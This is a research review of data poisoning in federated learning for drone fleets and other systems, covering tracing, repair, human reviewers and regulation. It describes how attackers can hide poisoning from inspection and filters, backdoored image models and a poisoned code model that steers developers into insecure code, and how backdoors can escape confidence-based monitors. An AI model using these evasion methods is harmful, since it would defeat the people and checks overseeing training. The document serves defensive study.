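Engineers who can't look at private data can train a model to imitate it and inspect the imitations instead. Augenstein, McMahan and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*. In one experiment, they planted a software fault that swapped black and white in some users' pictures of handwritten characters. They used federated learning to train two image generators, one on data from users for whom a classifier worked well and one on data from users for whom it worked badly. Comparing the two sets of synthetic characters revealed the fault. A similar experiment with text exposed a bug that joined the first two words of a sentence.

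To keep a generator from copying anyone's real data, the server trains it with differential privacy. In the simplest form of this guarantee, adding $k$ clients can multiply the probability of any result by at most

$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1, and training on clean clients has a 1% chance of producing synthetic pictures that would alarm a reviewer. One poisoned client can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, so the reviewer will almost certainly see nothing. With five poisoned clients, the formula no longer sets a useful limit.

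Synthetic examples are therefore better suited to finding faults that affect many clients than to finding a single attacker. Also, nobody was trying to hide the planted faults, whereas an attacker could hide the poisoning by training the generator on clean data and using poisoned data only for the main model.

### Isolating a client and returning to an earlier model

Once a reviewer has good reason to suspect a client, the operator can exclude its updates from the average. In the SHERPA tests this was enough to restore accuracy because the server excluded suspicious clients during training, but a client caught late has already changed the global model. Isolation should also be reversible, because the client's problem may be fixable. The client with skewed digits in VADAF needed better data, and a drone with a dirty lens could rejoin after the lens was cleaned.

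To undo damage, the operator can return to a saved copy of the global model. Suppose the server saves a copy every 25 rounds, a drone starts sending poisoned updates in round 120, and someone notices in round 200. The last clean copy is from round 100, so the fleet loses 100 rounds of training, including the honest drones' updates.

The operator usually won't know when the poisoning began. If somebody has found a picture that the model gets wrong, a reviewer can test saved copies of the model on it. If the mistake persists once it appears, the reviewer can find the first bad copy among eight in three tests, by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Poison can build up for several rounds before the answer changes, so it is safer to restore a copy earlier than the last one that passes.

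### Tracing a wrong answer to the clients behind it

Sometimes the first sign of an attack is a wrong answer from a model already in use, and no client is under suspicion. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed FLForensics for this case. During training, the server saves the global model and every client's update at certain rounds. After someone reports a picture $x$ that the model wrongly labels $y$, the server gives client $i$ the score

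$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

where $w_t$ is the global model in saved round $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update, $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $\ell$ measures how far the model is from giving the answer $y$. A positive score means that the client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Suppose that for one parameter the gradient is −2 and the step size is 1. A client that sent +0.3 scores 0.6, and one that sent −0.1 scores −0.2.

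An honest client can also score highly. If the model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a drone with many genuine pictures of speed limit signs will have pushed it towards that answer. So the server calculates a second score, $s_i'$, using a random picture with the same label. The honest drone should score highly on both, whereas an attacker mainly affects the chosen picture. The server groups clients by their two scores, keeps the groups whose average $s_i$ is positive, and flags those with a low ratio of $s_i'$ to $s_i$ as attackers.

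For example, three compromised drones might each score 6 and 1, and four honest drones might each score 4 and 5. The totals are 34 and 23, so the overall ratio of the second score to the first is 0.68. The server flags the compromised group because its ratio of 0.17 is below the overall ratio, and clears the honest group because its ratio of 1.25 is above it.

Jia and colleagues report that the method accurately traced attackers on five datasets, including attackers who adapted to it. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that the scores separate attackers from honest clients. However, the limit is an average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. If a reviewer submits an error that no attack caused, the published rule will label honest clients as attackers whenever any group has a positive score. A reviewer would need to check first whether an attack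 caused the error, and Jia and colleagues describe a way to adapt FLForensics to do this.

Saving the updates from ten drones over 40 rounds takes 3.2 gigabytes for a network of two million parameters, at about 8 megabytes per update. For a model of the same size, saving the 19.5 million contributions in Google's keyboard run would take 156 terabytes, unless the server kept only some rounds. The server also couldn't identify the phones that a reviewer traced. Under secure aggregation, the server has no individual updates to save.

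*Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions NL-FL, an approach that traces a model's decisions to the sources of its training data.

### Repairing the model without full retraining

After the operator has identified the attackers, the most thorough remedy is to retrain from the beginning without them, but every honest client must then repeat its work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) proposed *FedRecover*, which reduces this work by having the server estimate most of the honest clients' new updates from the old ones it has saved.

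The server restarts from the original, untrained model. In each round, it takes the update that a client sent in that round the first time and corrects it for the difference between the old global model and the new one. Suppose a client sent −0.10 when a parameter stood at 2.0 and −0.16 when it stood at 2.2. The update therefore falls by 0.3 for each unit the parameter rises. If the parameter now stands at 1.9, the server estimates an update of −0.07 without contacting the client. For a full network, the server approximates how the update changes with all the parameters at once.

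The estimates drift, so clients still compute real updates in the first rounds, at regular intervals, in the last rounds and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. If training took 2,000 rounds and clients compute updates in the first 20, the last five and every tenth round in between, they take part in about 222 rounds, or 11% of the original number, plus any with abnormal estimates. In tests on four datasets, Cao and colleagues found that the recovered models were about as accurate as fully retrained ones after both untargeted and backdoor attacks.

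Crab, a later method that Jiang, Shen and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines repair with rollback. It starts from a saved model that the attackers had not yet changed much and keeps only part of the training history, which reduces time and storage.

These repairs depend on the reviewer correctly identifying the compromised clients. If the reviewer misses one, the server will rebuild the model partly from poisoned updates. If the reviewer accuses an honest client, the new model loses that client's data. For ten drones whose training normally finishes within 40 rounds, as on Ottun's testbed, it may be simpler to inspect every machine and retrain from scratch.

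## Studies of people as reviewers

Before an operator can repair a model or retrain it from scratch, someone has to tell poisoned clients and images from clean ones. Experiments with human participants give some idea of how often people would get this right. Most participants did tasks other than checking a fleet's training data, such as writing software or commanding robots, and some of the results apply to a fleet only by analogy.

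### Recognising altered pictures

The most direct evidence comes from *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which tested 40 people on photographs of traffic signs. The study mixed 25 photographs with an altered copy of each. Participants learned how the alteration worked, then judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. The study did this for five kinds of backdoor trigger and collected 2,000 answers for each.

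| Alteration | Altered pictures recognised | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small patch | 91.3% | 6.1% |
| Second image blended in | 98.6% | 10.1% |
| Stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 61.4% | 17.4% |

WaNet, Nguyen and Tran's own method, bends the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. Participants were most likely to notice when a round sign looked a little uneven or a straight edge curved. They missed 38.6% of the altered pictures but flagged only 17.4% of the genuine ones, so they were clearly noticing some of the changes. Nguyen and Tran nevertheless conclude that people can't detect these pictures, and they compare the 38.6% with the 50% expected from guessing. That comparison leaves out the genuine pictures, half of which participants would also have flagged if they had been guessing.

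The test was easier than real reviewing. Half of the pictures were altered, participants knew which kind of alteration to look for, and the same set included the original of every altered picture, so they could sometimes compare the two. But it was also harder in one way, because participants judged only the picture. In a poisoned training set, a warped stop sign would also carry the attacker's false label, giving a reviewer a second clue.

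These results apply fairly directly to a drone fleet whose operator is allowed to look at the images, since an image looks the same however the model is trained. They do not help with phones, because nobody at the server is allowed to see the data.

### How much a spot check finds

Suppose ten drones hold equal numbers of images, and an attacker has poisoned 5% of the images on one of them. Only 0.5% of the fleet's images are then poisoned. If $q$ is the poisoned fraction of the images that a reviewer draws from, $r$ is the fraction of poisoned images that the reviewer recognises, and $n$ is the number checked, the chance of finding at least one is

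$$P = 1 - (1 - qr)^n$$

A random check of 200 images from the whole fleet has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. If the reviewer recognises only three in ten poisoned images, the chance of finding one is 26%. The table compares this with checking 200 images from the poisoned drone alone.

| Poisoned images that the reviewer recognises | 200 images from the whole fleet | 200 images from the poisoned drone |
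| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (assumed) | 26% | 95% |
| 61% (as for warping) | 46% | Over 99% |
| 91% (as for patches) | 60% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 63% | Over 99% |

A reviewer who recognises three in ten poisoned images would have to check about 2,000 random images to have a 95% chance of finding one. If a monitor had flagged the drone that supplied them, checking 200 of that drone's images would be enough. An accurate flag can therefore save a reviewer far more work than getting better at recognising poisoned images.

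The formula leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal when the poison is subtle. At the rates Nguyen and Tran measured for warping, a reviewer would flag about 35 of 200 images from a clean drone and about 39 from the poisoned one (six poisoned and 33 clean). The count for a clean drone would vary by about five between samples by chance, so the reviewer couldn't identify the poisoned drone by counting flagged images. With visible patches, the counts would be about 12 for a clean drone and 21 for the poisoned one, so the poisoned drone would usually stand out.

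To confirm suspected warping, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as a wrong label, the same distortion in many pictures or the original from the drone's camera.

### Accepting what a program suggests

A reviewer who works with a monitor also has to decide how far to trust it. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues studied a related problem among software developers. They poisoned a code-writing model, CodeGen, so that it suggested insecure code in response to ordinary-looking requests. They asked 30 professional developers to encrypt social security numbers, look up student records in a database and find the internet address of a website.

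Ten developers used the poisoned model as a code generator, which writes code from a description in English. Another ten used it for code completion, which suggests the next few words as the developer types. The other ten had no assistant. The researchers did not tell anyone that the model was poisoned.

The table shows the percentage of developers whose finished code contained each weakness. The figures in brackets are the percentages who introduced the weakness by accepting a poisoned suggestion.

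| Weakness | No assistant | Code completion | Code generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption key written into the program | 44 | 80 (40) | 100 (90) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11 | 30 (30) | 80 (80) |
| Database open to injected commands | 90 | 80 (30) | 90 (90) |
| Operating system open to injected commands | 20 | 50 (30) | 70 (70) |

Developers with the code generator accepted most of the poisoned suggestions, but this did not always make their programs worse. In the database task, nine out of ten developers without an assistant made the same mistake. The two groups differed most clearly in their choice of encryption mode. Eight developers with the generator chose the weak option, compared with one of the nine who completed the task without an assistant.

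The study had no group with a clean assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of relying on any assistant. Oh and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot were vulnerable, although nobody had poisoned Copilot for the test.

Security expertise gave little protection. None of the eight security specialists who had an assistant used a secure encryption key, while two of the 12 other developers did. Most of the specialists already knew about the kinds of weakness involved, but they said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available. One said he was too rushed to make sure the code was secure. The groups were too small to show that specialists do worse, but the results give no sign that they do much better.

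The developers' behaviour also differed from the trust reported in a separate survey of 238 people, most of them students. Of these, 151 gave reasons for trusting code completion and only 44 gave reasons for trusting code generators, yet developers in the laboratory accepted far more poisoned code from the generator. An operator who wants to know whether reviewers trust a monitor too much should therefore observe how they act on its advice as well as ask them.

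This is only an analogy for reviewing a fleet. The developers were trying to finish programs, nobody had asked them to look for poison, and they saw a poisoned model's output instead of its training data. A reviewer who expects an attack would probably be more careful. But a busy reviewer could act with the same haste and clear every drone that the monitor hasn't flagged.

One developer avoided the generator during the website task because she thought that seeing its answer first would stop her from considering other solutions. Reviewers could likewise judge a sample of images before they see the monitor's verdict. Oh and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

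### Working through false flags

With ten poisoned drones among 1,000, a monitor that is right 80% of the time would wrongly flag about 25 drones for every poisoned one it caught. Ottun warns in a thesis that approving every decision can cause delays and "decision fatigue", and that following many AI systems at once puts a heavy mental burden on people, but does not measure either effect.

Ottun suggests having several experts agree on a verdict, though this would be hard to do in real time. Nguyen and Tran's figures imply that if three people judged each picture independently and the majority decided, they would recognise 67% of the warped pictures instead of 61%, and wrongly flag 8% of the genuine ones instead of 17%. The main benefit would be fewer false alarms, at three times the labour. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some warped pictures are harder to spot than others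 and all three reviewers would tend to miss the same ones.

Neither the sign test nor the coding study shows how people behave after weeks of mostly false alarms. Participants in the sign test knew that many of the pictures were altered. A reviewer who checks 25 healthy drones for every poisoned one might start to clear drones without looking closely. An operator could measure this by regularly adding a few altered images to the reviewers' work and recording how many they catch. If the catch rate fell over the months, the operator could send fewer flags to each person or rotate the work.

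### How many drones one person can watch

Estimates of how many machines a person can handle vary widely. *SHIELD* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that a person can't supervise more than a dozen drones without losing track of the situation. But single operators directed swarms many times that size in field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

The final exercise took place at an army training site in Kentucky in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two commanders who took turns running one team's swarm. On one shift, the commander had 81 real vehicles and 125 simulated ones. They write that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 heterogeneous robots.

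The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave groups of vehicles tasks, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software chose suitable vehicles and planned their routes, and drones with low batteries flew back by themselves. Much of the mission followed a plan prepared in advance. Other people swapped the batteries and watched for safety problems. In the second team's system, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), robots could bid for tasks, so the operator also didn't have to assign every job.

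The two claims are compatible, because a person who has to follow each drone separately might well lose track after a dozen, while someone who commands groups can handle a hundred or more. Reviewing data is closer to following drones separately, because the reviewer has to examine one machine's images or records at a time. The commanders in Kentucky also never had to decide whether a camera image was genuine. Their vehicles identified targets and hazards by reading printed codes, which software matched against a list.

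Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from sensor readings, including heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload. But the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from a model of a different task for the visual part of the workload, which is probably the most important part for someone who inspects pictures. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

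Both commanders had helped develop the system and been on the project since 2017, so a newly trained operator might find the job harder. A low workload also doesn't prove that the commanders noticed everything they should have. In the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams calls the work a first step towards the data needed for large delivery fleets.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people a task that did require watching individual drones. The participants watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and they had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between clips. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones that changed in size by larger amounts.

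Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. When a swarm suddenly grew by eight, people did worse than when the previous clip had already shown the larger swarm. When it shrank by eight, they did slightly better. After small reductions, people still tended to report a higher workload than the new size would normally cause. Hunt and colleagues show these patterns in graphs but don't report significance tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

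They also argue that no universal limit on swarm size is practical, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves. They note that software in a real system could often report a missing drone automatically.

Most checks of training data can wait in a queue, so the hours each check takes matter more than the number of drones a person can watch at once. Hunt and colleagues' result may be more relevant when flags arrive in bursts. If a monitor that usually flags one drone a day suddenly flags 12, a reviewer could be less accurate just when an attack is under way. Giving the reviewer a few flags at a time might help, provided the operator keeps all 12 drones out of training in the meantime.

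### Asking a person only about unclear cases

SHIELD is designed to require few human decisions. Its software detects suspicious drones, isolates them and tries to restore normal operation. It shows the operator a yes-or-no question only when a case is ambiguous.

The software decides this partly from "vacuity", a measure of how little evidence it has. In the standard definition, if there are $K$ possible answers and the program has gathered $e_k$ units of evidence for answer $k$, the vacuity is

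$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}$$

Suppose the possible answers are "normal" and "compromised". The vacuity is 1 with no evidence and falls to 0.2 with eight units of evidence, whether all eight support the same answer or four support each. A program that relied on vacuity alone could therefore fail to ask about a case with plenty of conflicting evidence.

Wasif and colleagues tested SHIELD in simulated surveillance missions with 8 to 32 drones and six kinds of attack, including false satellite-positioning signals, jamming and malware. SHIELD detected more than 80% of compromised drones, with a false-positive rate below 15%. It needed 53% fewer human interventions than the comparison systems, and mission success improved by up to 60% in relative terms.

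If the rates were exactly 80% and 15%, a swarm of 32 drones, four of them compromised, would produce about three correct detections and four false ones. The 53% figure is based on interventions in simulated missions. It doesn't measure whether real operators would answer the yes-or-no questions correctly or still understand the situation after a long period without any questions.

The attacks in these tests disrupted drones during a mission, whereas data poisoning corrupts a model during training. Sharing decisions in this way could still work for a federated fleet. The server could exclude obviously corrupted clients automatically and send doubtful ones to a technician. But a model with a backdoor can have strong evidence for the wrong answer, because the attacker trained it on many examples of that answer. Its vacuity would be low, and the software might never refer the case to a person.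 *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) places SHIELD among methods that work within the digital system, and proposes a last line of defence outside it.

### Asking participants for better data

People could also help before any monitor flags a problem, by collecting better data. Ottun proposes "social-aware" federated learning, in which people can pass a data-collection task to a friend if their own device lacks a suitable sensor or is low on power. Ottun expects this to bring in more varied data and make malicious contributions less likely, because people would work with others they trust.

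The user study had 30 participants in groups of three, and most came with people they knew. They first bid in an auction, saying how much money they would want for various sensing tasks. On average, they asked for €10 to share their location and €5 to take a photograph or record a sound, which suggests that contributors want more money for more private data.

The researchers then gave each person in a group a different phone. One had a high-quality camera, one had a thermal camera and one measured air quality. Everyone had five minutes to do four tasks or pass them on. They could do two on their own phones but had to delegate the other two. In half the groups, the person who did a delegated task received the full payment of €1. In the other half, the person who passed it on could keep part of the money.

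Average earnings were €3.00 with full payment and €2.40 with shared payment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants passed more tasks on under full payment but accepted roughly the same number under both arrangements, so they must have rejected a larger share under full payment. Ottun concludes that paying both people works best, and that people were more likely to reject a task if they received only part of the payment, but this second conclusion is the opposite of what these results indicate.

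The study shows that people will collect data for one another if somebody pays them. It didn't measure the quality of the pictures or readings, and no participant had to recognise poisoned data. The thesis says elsewhere that the approach improves both data quality and model performance, and supports this with a separate analysis of federated training. With 50 clients, training took more than 80 rounds when each client supplied four examples and fewer than ten when each supplied 32. That shows the value of more data, whether or not it comes from friends. In discussing the study, Ottun says that its effect on models still needs to be measured.

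Ottun notes that an attacker who steals someone's digital identity can exploit the trust of that person's contacts, and that malware can corrupt a friend's data without the friend noticing. An operator would therefore still have to check delegated data for poison.

A similar study could test whether participants improve the data. Researchers could secretly blur or mislabel some of the pictures people receive from friends, and ask the recipients to replace any that look wrong. They could count how many bad pictures people replaced and how many good ones they threw away, and compare models trained on the data before and after the check.

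## Deployed systems, practitioner surveys and official rules

In 2020, researchers at the Finnish security company F-Secure reviewed clients that a monitor had flagged during federated training, which nobody in the studies above did. They ran a poisoning filter for three months on data from real computers and then investigated some of the clients it had flagged. The work was part of SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics of AI that is unrelated to the defence of the same name.

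### Learning which programs start which

*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) studies a model that looks for intruders by learning how programs normally start one another. In the paper's example, Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word almost never starts the command prompt. If it does, someone has probably opened a malicious document sent by email.

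Each client counts how often one program starts another and sends its table of counts to a server, which adds the tables together. Write $c(a,b)$ for the number of times program $a$ started program $b$, $c(a)$ for all the launches by $a$, $c(b)$ for all the launches of $b$, and $T$ for the total. Leaving out some small constants, the score is

$$\text{score}(a,b) = \frac{c(a,b)/T}{\bigl(c(a)/T\bigr)\bigl(c(b)/T\bigr)}$$

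and a low score means that the launch is suspicious. Suppose that out of a million launches, Word makes 10,000 and the command prompt is the program launched in 20,000. If the two programs had nothing to do with each other, Word would start the command prompt about 200 times. If it really did so twice, the score is 0.01. An attacker with one client can report 198 more such launches, which raises the score to 0.97 and makes the launch look normal.

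The system then sorts launches into anomaly categories, with the most common in category 1. It uses no neural network, and each contribution is a table that a person can read. The server adds the counts instead of averaging them, so a client that reports more launches has more influence.

### Attacks from one computer

Kirichenko and colleagues collected a day's data on about 22.5 million launches from 247 working computers and simulated attacks on it. The attacker controlled one client and wanted a suspicious launch to pass as normal.

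Inflating the count for that launch worked about half the time when the attacker inserted the calculated number, and every time when the attacker inserted 20% more. A few hundred or a few thousand false launches were enough if one of the two programs was not very common. The average client reported 91,000 launches a day, so an addition of that size would hardly show.

The attacker can also leave that count alone and report many other rare launches, so that the planned one looks less unusual. With 9,047 false launches, one target fell from category 50 to category 30, on a scale up to 90. A second target fell from 40 to 10, but this took 345,466 false launches. Another attack used negative counts, which a server can reject.

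Kirichenko and colleagues think a security analyst might miss the smaller change, because many other events received similar scores and the model varies slightly from day to day. They expect the larger change to raise suspicion. But the busiest client in their data reported 5.6 million launches in a day, a quarter of the total, so an attacker on that machine could have hidden even 345,466 false launches.

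### A filter for unusual contributions

Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, designed a filter called EE-detection, where EE stands for elliptic envelope. It reduces each contribution to 18 numbers, two for each of nine anomaly categories: the share of the client's launches that fall into the category and the share that comes from the most frequent pair of programs in it. The filter fits an elliptical boundary around contributions from honest clients, and the server discards any new contribution that falls outside. A setting controls what fraction of the honest contributions the boundary may leave out, and the researchers mainly used 5% and 0.1%.

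The researchers compared it with AUROR, an older method that splits the clients into two groups on each of the 18 numbers and treats the smaller group as suspicious. The server removes a client that falls in the smaller group at least four times. The tests used five target launches and 3,149 real contributions, some of which the researchers poisoned.

| Test | AUROR | EE-detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
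| Inflated count: caught out of 1,000 | 875 to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inflated count: precision | 68% to 72% | 85% to 87% |
| Many rare launches: caught out of 1,000 | 664 to 963 | 1,000 |
| Many rare launches: precision | 62% to 72% | Over 99% |
| Inflated count divided among 50 clients: caught | 7 to 47 | 49 or 50 |
| No attack: honest contributions flagged | 568 | 241 |

These precision figures come from tests in which almost a third of the contributions were poisoned. With a single poisoned contribution and 241 false flags, precision would be 0.4%. False flags also depend on the setting. EE-detection wrongly flagged 6.1% of 18,736 honest contributions at the 5% setting, which the tests with inflated counts used, and 0.1% at the 0.1% setting. In a smaller test, the 0.1% setting missed 23 of 4,500 poisoned contributions, so it greatly reduced false flags with little loss of detection.

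AUROR's false flags are harder to interpret. It flagged 18% of the 3,149 honest contributions but only 0.3% (about 56) of the larger set, even though the larger set covered the same clients and included the same day. AUROR compares contributions with one another, so its results can depend on which contributions are in the set, but Marchal and colleagues don't explain why the difference is so large.

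Robust aggregation did badly on this data. Ten attackers among the 3,149 clients (0.3%) defeated the median for all five targets. The server took the median over only the clients that reported a launch, and just one to five honest clients had reported each target launch, so the attackers were in the majority. Even without an attack, the median moved common launches by nearly one anomaly category on average, compared with 0.14 categories for EE-detection.

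### Three months of flags

For the long test, Marchal and colleagues trained EE-detection on more than 250,000 contributions from a week in June 2020. They chose the 0.1% setting and ran the filter from 5 July to 5 October on an experimental version of the system, which received over 40,000 contributions a day. The filter discarded between 20 and 80 a day, about 40 on average. The researchers never retrained it, but the number discarded didn't gradually rise as people installed new software. The daily count varied most in July and early August, probably because of holidays.

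The researchers expected no attacks and treated the flags as false positives. Most flagged clients appeared only once, but a few dozen had 10 to 45 contributions flagged. The researchers examined the launch records of 20 of these repeat cases. They don't describe how they arrived at each explanation, so the last column of the table is an inference about what a reviewer would need to know.

| What the researchers found | Clients | What would help a reviewer recognise it |
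| --- | --- | --- |
| Server repeating maintenance tasks | 5 | The machine's role |
| Rare but harmless software that launches many processes | 4 | Which programs the owner uses |
| Monitoring software only just installed | 3 | The installation date |
| New software, updates or troubleshooting | 3 | Maintenance records |
| Authorised attack on the machine to test its security | 2 | The schedule of such tests |
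| Malfunction that launched the same process repeatedly | 1 | The launch records themselves |
| Unusual work, such as analysing malware | 1 | The user's job |
| Nothing abnormal | 1 | – |

Nineteen of the 20 clients had something unusual, so the filter was detecting real differences, but none of these differences was poisoning. Three clients were running malicious processes for legitimate reasons. A hired tester and a real intruder could look much the same in the launch records, so a reviewer would have to ask the customer which it was.

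The reviewers also had an advantage that most federated systems would not give them. They could read which programs each computer had started.

The investigation can't rule out an attack on the system. The researchers examined only clients that were flagged repeatedly, but in the simulations one poisoned contribution was enough to corrupt the next global model, so a real attacker might have been flagged only once. They attribute the single flags to brief, harmless oddities, which is likely but untested. They also didn't add poisoned contributions to the three-month run, so it measures false flags but not how many attacks the filter would have caught in daily use.

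Assuming each flag took ten minutes to check, 40 flags a day would have taken one person almost seven hours. If the 5% setting had flagged 6.1% of 40,000 contributions, as it did in the earlier test, the checks would have taken about 400 hours a day. The filter discarded flagged contributions automatically, so training could continue without waiting for a reviewer, who would decide afterwards whether the exclusions were right.

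Marchal and colleagues suggest listing known exceptions or training a separate model for servers, but an attacker who took over a listed machine could then poison the model without being flagged. They also argue that excluding an honest client is sometimes useful, because the model shouldn't learn to treat a malfunction or a security test as normal. When automatic detection is not precise or confident enough, they recommend a managed monitoring service, which would presumably employ analysts.

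### No public record of a poisoned fleet

There seems to be no public record of anyone poisoning a deployed federated system or a drone fleet's training data. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021), F-Secure's summary of the research, described practical attacks on real machine-learning systems of any kind as "close to non-existent". Researchers have since developed more attacks. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning, includes more than 32 attack and defence strategies.

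According to its abstract, *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) covers examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. The abstract describes each example as drawing on "documented incidents, academic research, or industry reports", so an example need not be a real attack, and it names no attacked system.

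The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against frequent, conspicuous ones. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors, which are designed to go unnoticed. Phone keyboards have used federated learning for years, and users would probably have noticed if their predictions had turned to nonsense. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) points out that developers who can't look at the training data have fewer ways to detect poison. If poisoning made a hospital model perform badly for one group of patients, it might look like an ordinary training failure. A company that did discover an attack might also prefer not to publicise it.

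There may also be few drone systems to attack. Thomas (2026) reports in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering letting drones learn on the battlefield. Armed forces that adopted this practice would have good reason to keep any poisoning secret.

In March 2016, users taught Microsoft's centrally trained chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and the company withdrew it within a day. Kirichenko and colleagues cite Tay as a rare example of data poisoning that made the news. The poisoning was easy to discover because the chatbot posted the results in public.

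The closest recent drone incident was an attack on software rather than training data. Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026) relays a report by the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that unknown attackers had put malware on an update server at Quantum Systems, a German drone maker. Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) adds that the attackers disguised the malware as an official update to the flight-planning software for the company's Vector reconnaissance drones. Udinmwen's *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (2026) identifies the software as Qbase.

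According to Kommersant, the fake update reached servers of the German armed forces and other customers before a check there revealed it. The armed forces temporarily grounded all their drones from this manufacturer. Federalna quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the threat was quickly contained and posed no risk to the drones' operators.

An intruder who reached the server of a federated fleet in this way could replace the global model without controlling any clients. Reviewers would also find a poisoned model harder to recognise than a fake program. A customer can compare a software update with the version the manufacturer meant to release, but a global model changes after every round of honest training, so a difference from the previous version does not show that someone tampered with it.

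### Surveys of practitioners

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. The organisations named data poisoning more often than any other attack on machine learning as the one that would affect them most. Kumar and colleagues thought the publicity around Tay might be one reason. Yet 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, which helps to explain why an attack might go unrecognised.

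Two years later, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues published interviews with 15 practitioners in *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*. Participants often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems, such as break-ins. Staff who don't make this distinction could restore a hacked server without checking whether the intruder had changed the training data.

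For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks and concerns. Practitioners who already knew about the subject perceived the threats differently, so a company's reported level of concern partly reflects what its staff know. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how they use AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied kinds of attack. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers would rarely have.

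None of these surveys was specifically about federated learning, and respondents could report only attacks they had noticed, so the answers can't show how common poisoning is. They do suggest that many companies would need outside help to investigate a flagged client.

### What the rules ask of people

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight and poisoning in separate articles. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. It cites no evidence that people with these powers would notice a poisoned model.

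Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article doesn't require a person to carry out any of these measures, so an automatic filter could satisfy it. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pretrained components, not forging local updates.

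As passed in 2024, the Act applied these articles to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A supplier therefore needs to check the current text of the Act to find its deadline.

The two articles wouldn't apply to many of the machines in the drone and vehicle experiments. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. It leaves the detailed requirements for road vehicles, and for drones under EU aviation-safety law, to separate vehicle and aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account. A model that only sorts photographs of litter probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

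In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy, the source of the poisoning definitions used earlier, is voluntary. It describes attacks, technical defences and the limits of those defences, but it doesn't require human review of data or models.

In May 2025, security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published practical advice in *AI Data Security*. They recommend recording where data came from, using digital signatures to reveal unauthorised changes, and screening for anomalies before training. A signature can show that nobody altered a drone's picture after it was signed, but the drone will also sign a picture taken through a smeared lens. The agencies list federated learning as a way to protect privacy, but it would leave much of the recommended screening to the clients, including any that an attacker controls.

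US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though it is often described that way. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must also approve the development and, later, the deployment of some autonomous weapons.

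This judgement concerns the use of force, not the weapon's training data, so an operator could approve an attack because a poisoned model had misidentified the target. The directive's testing requirements are more relevant to poisoning because they include realistic trials against opponents who adapt, and new tests after changes to the system. A fleet that retrained its model every night would need either a very fast test procedure or a rule against using each new model until testing is finished.
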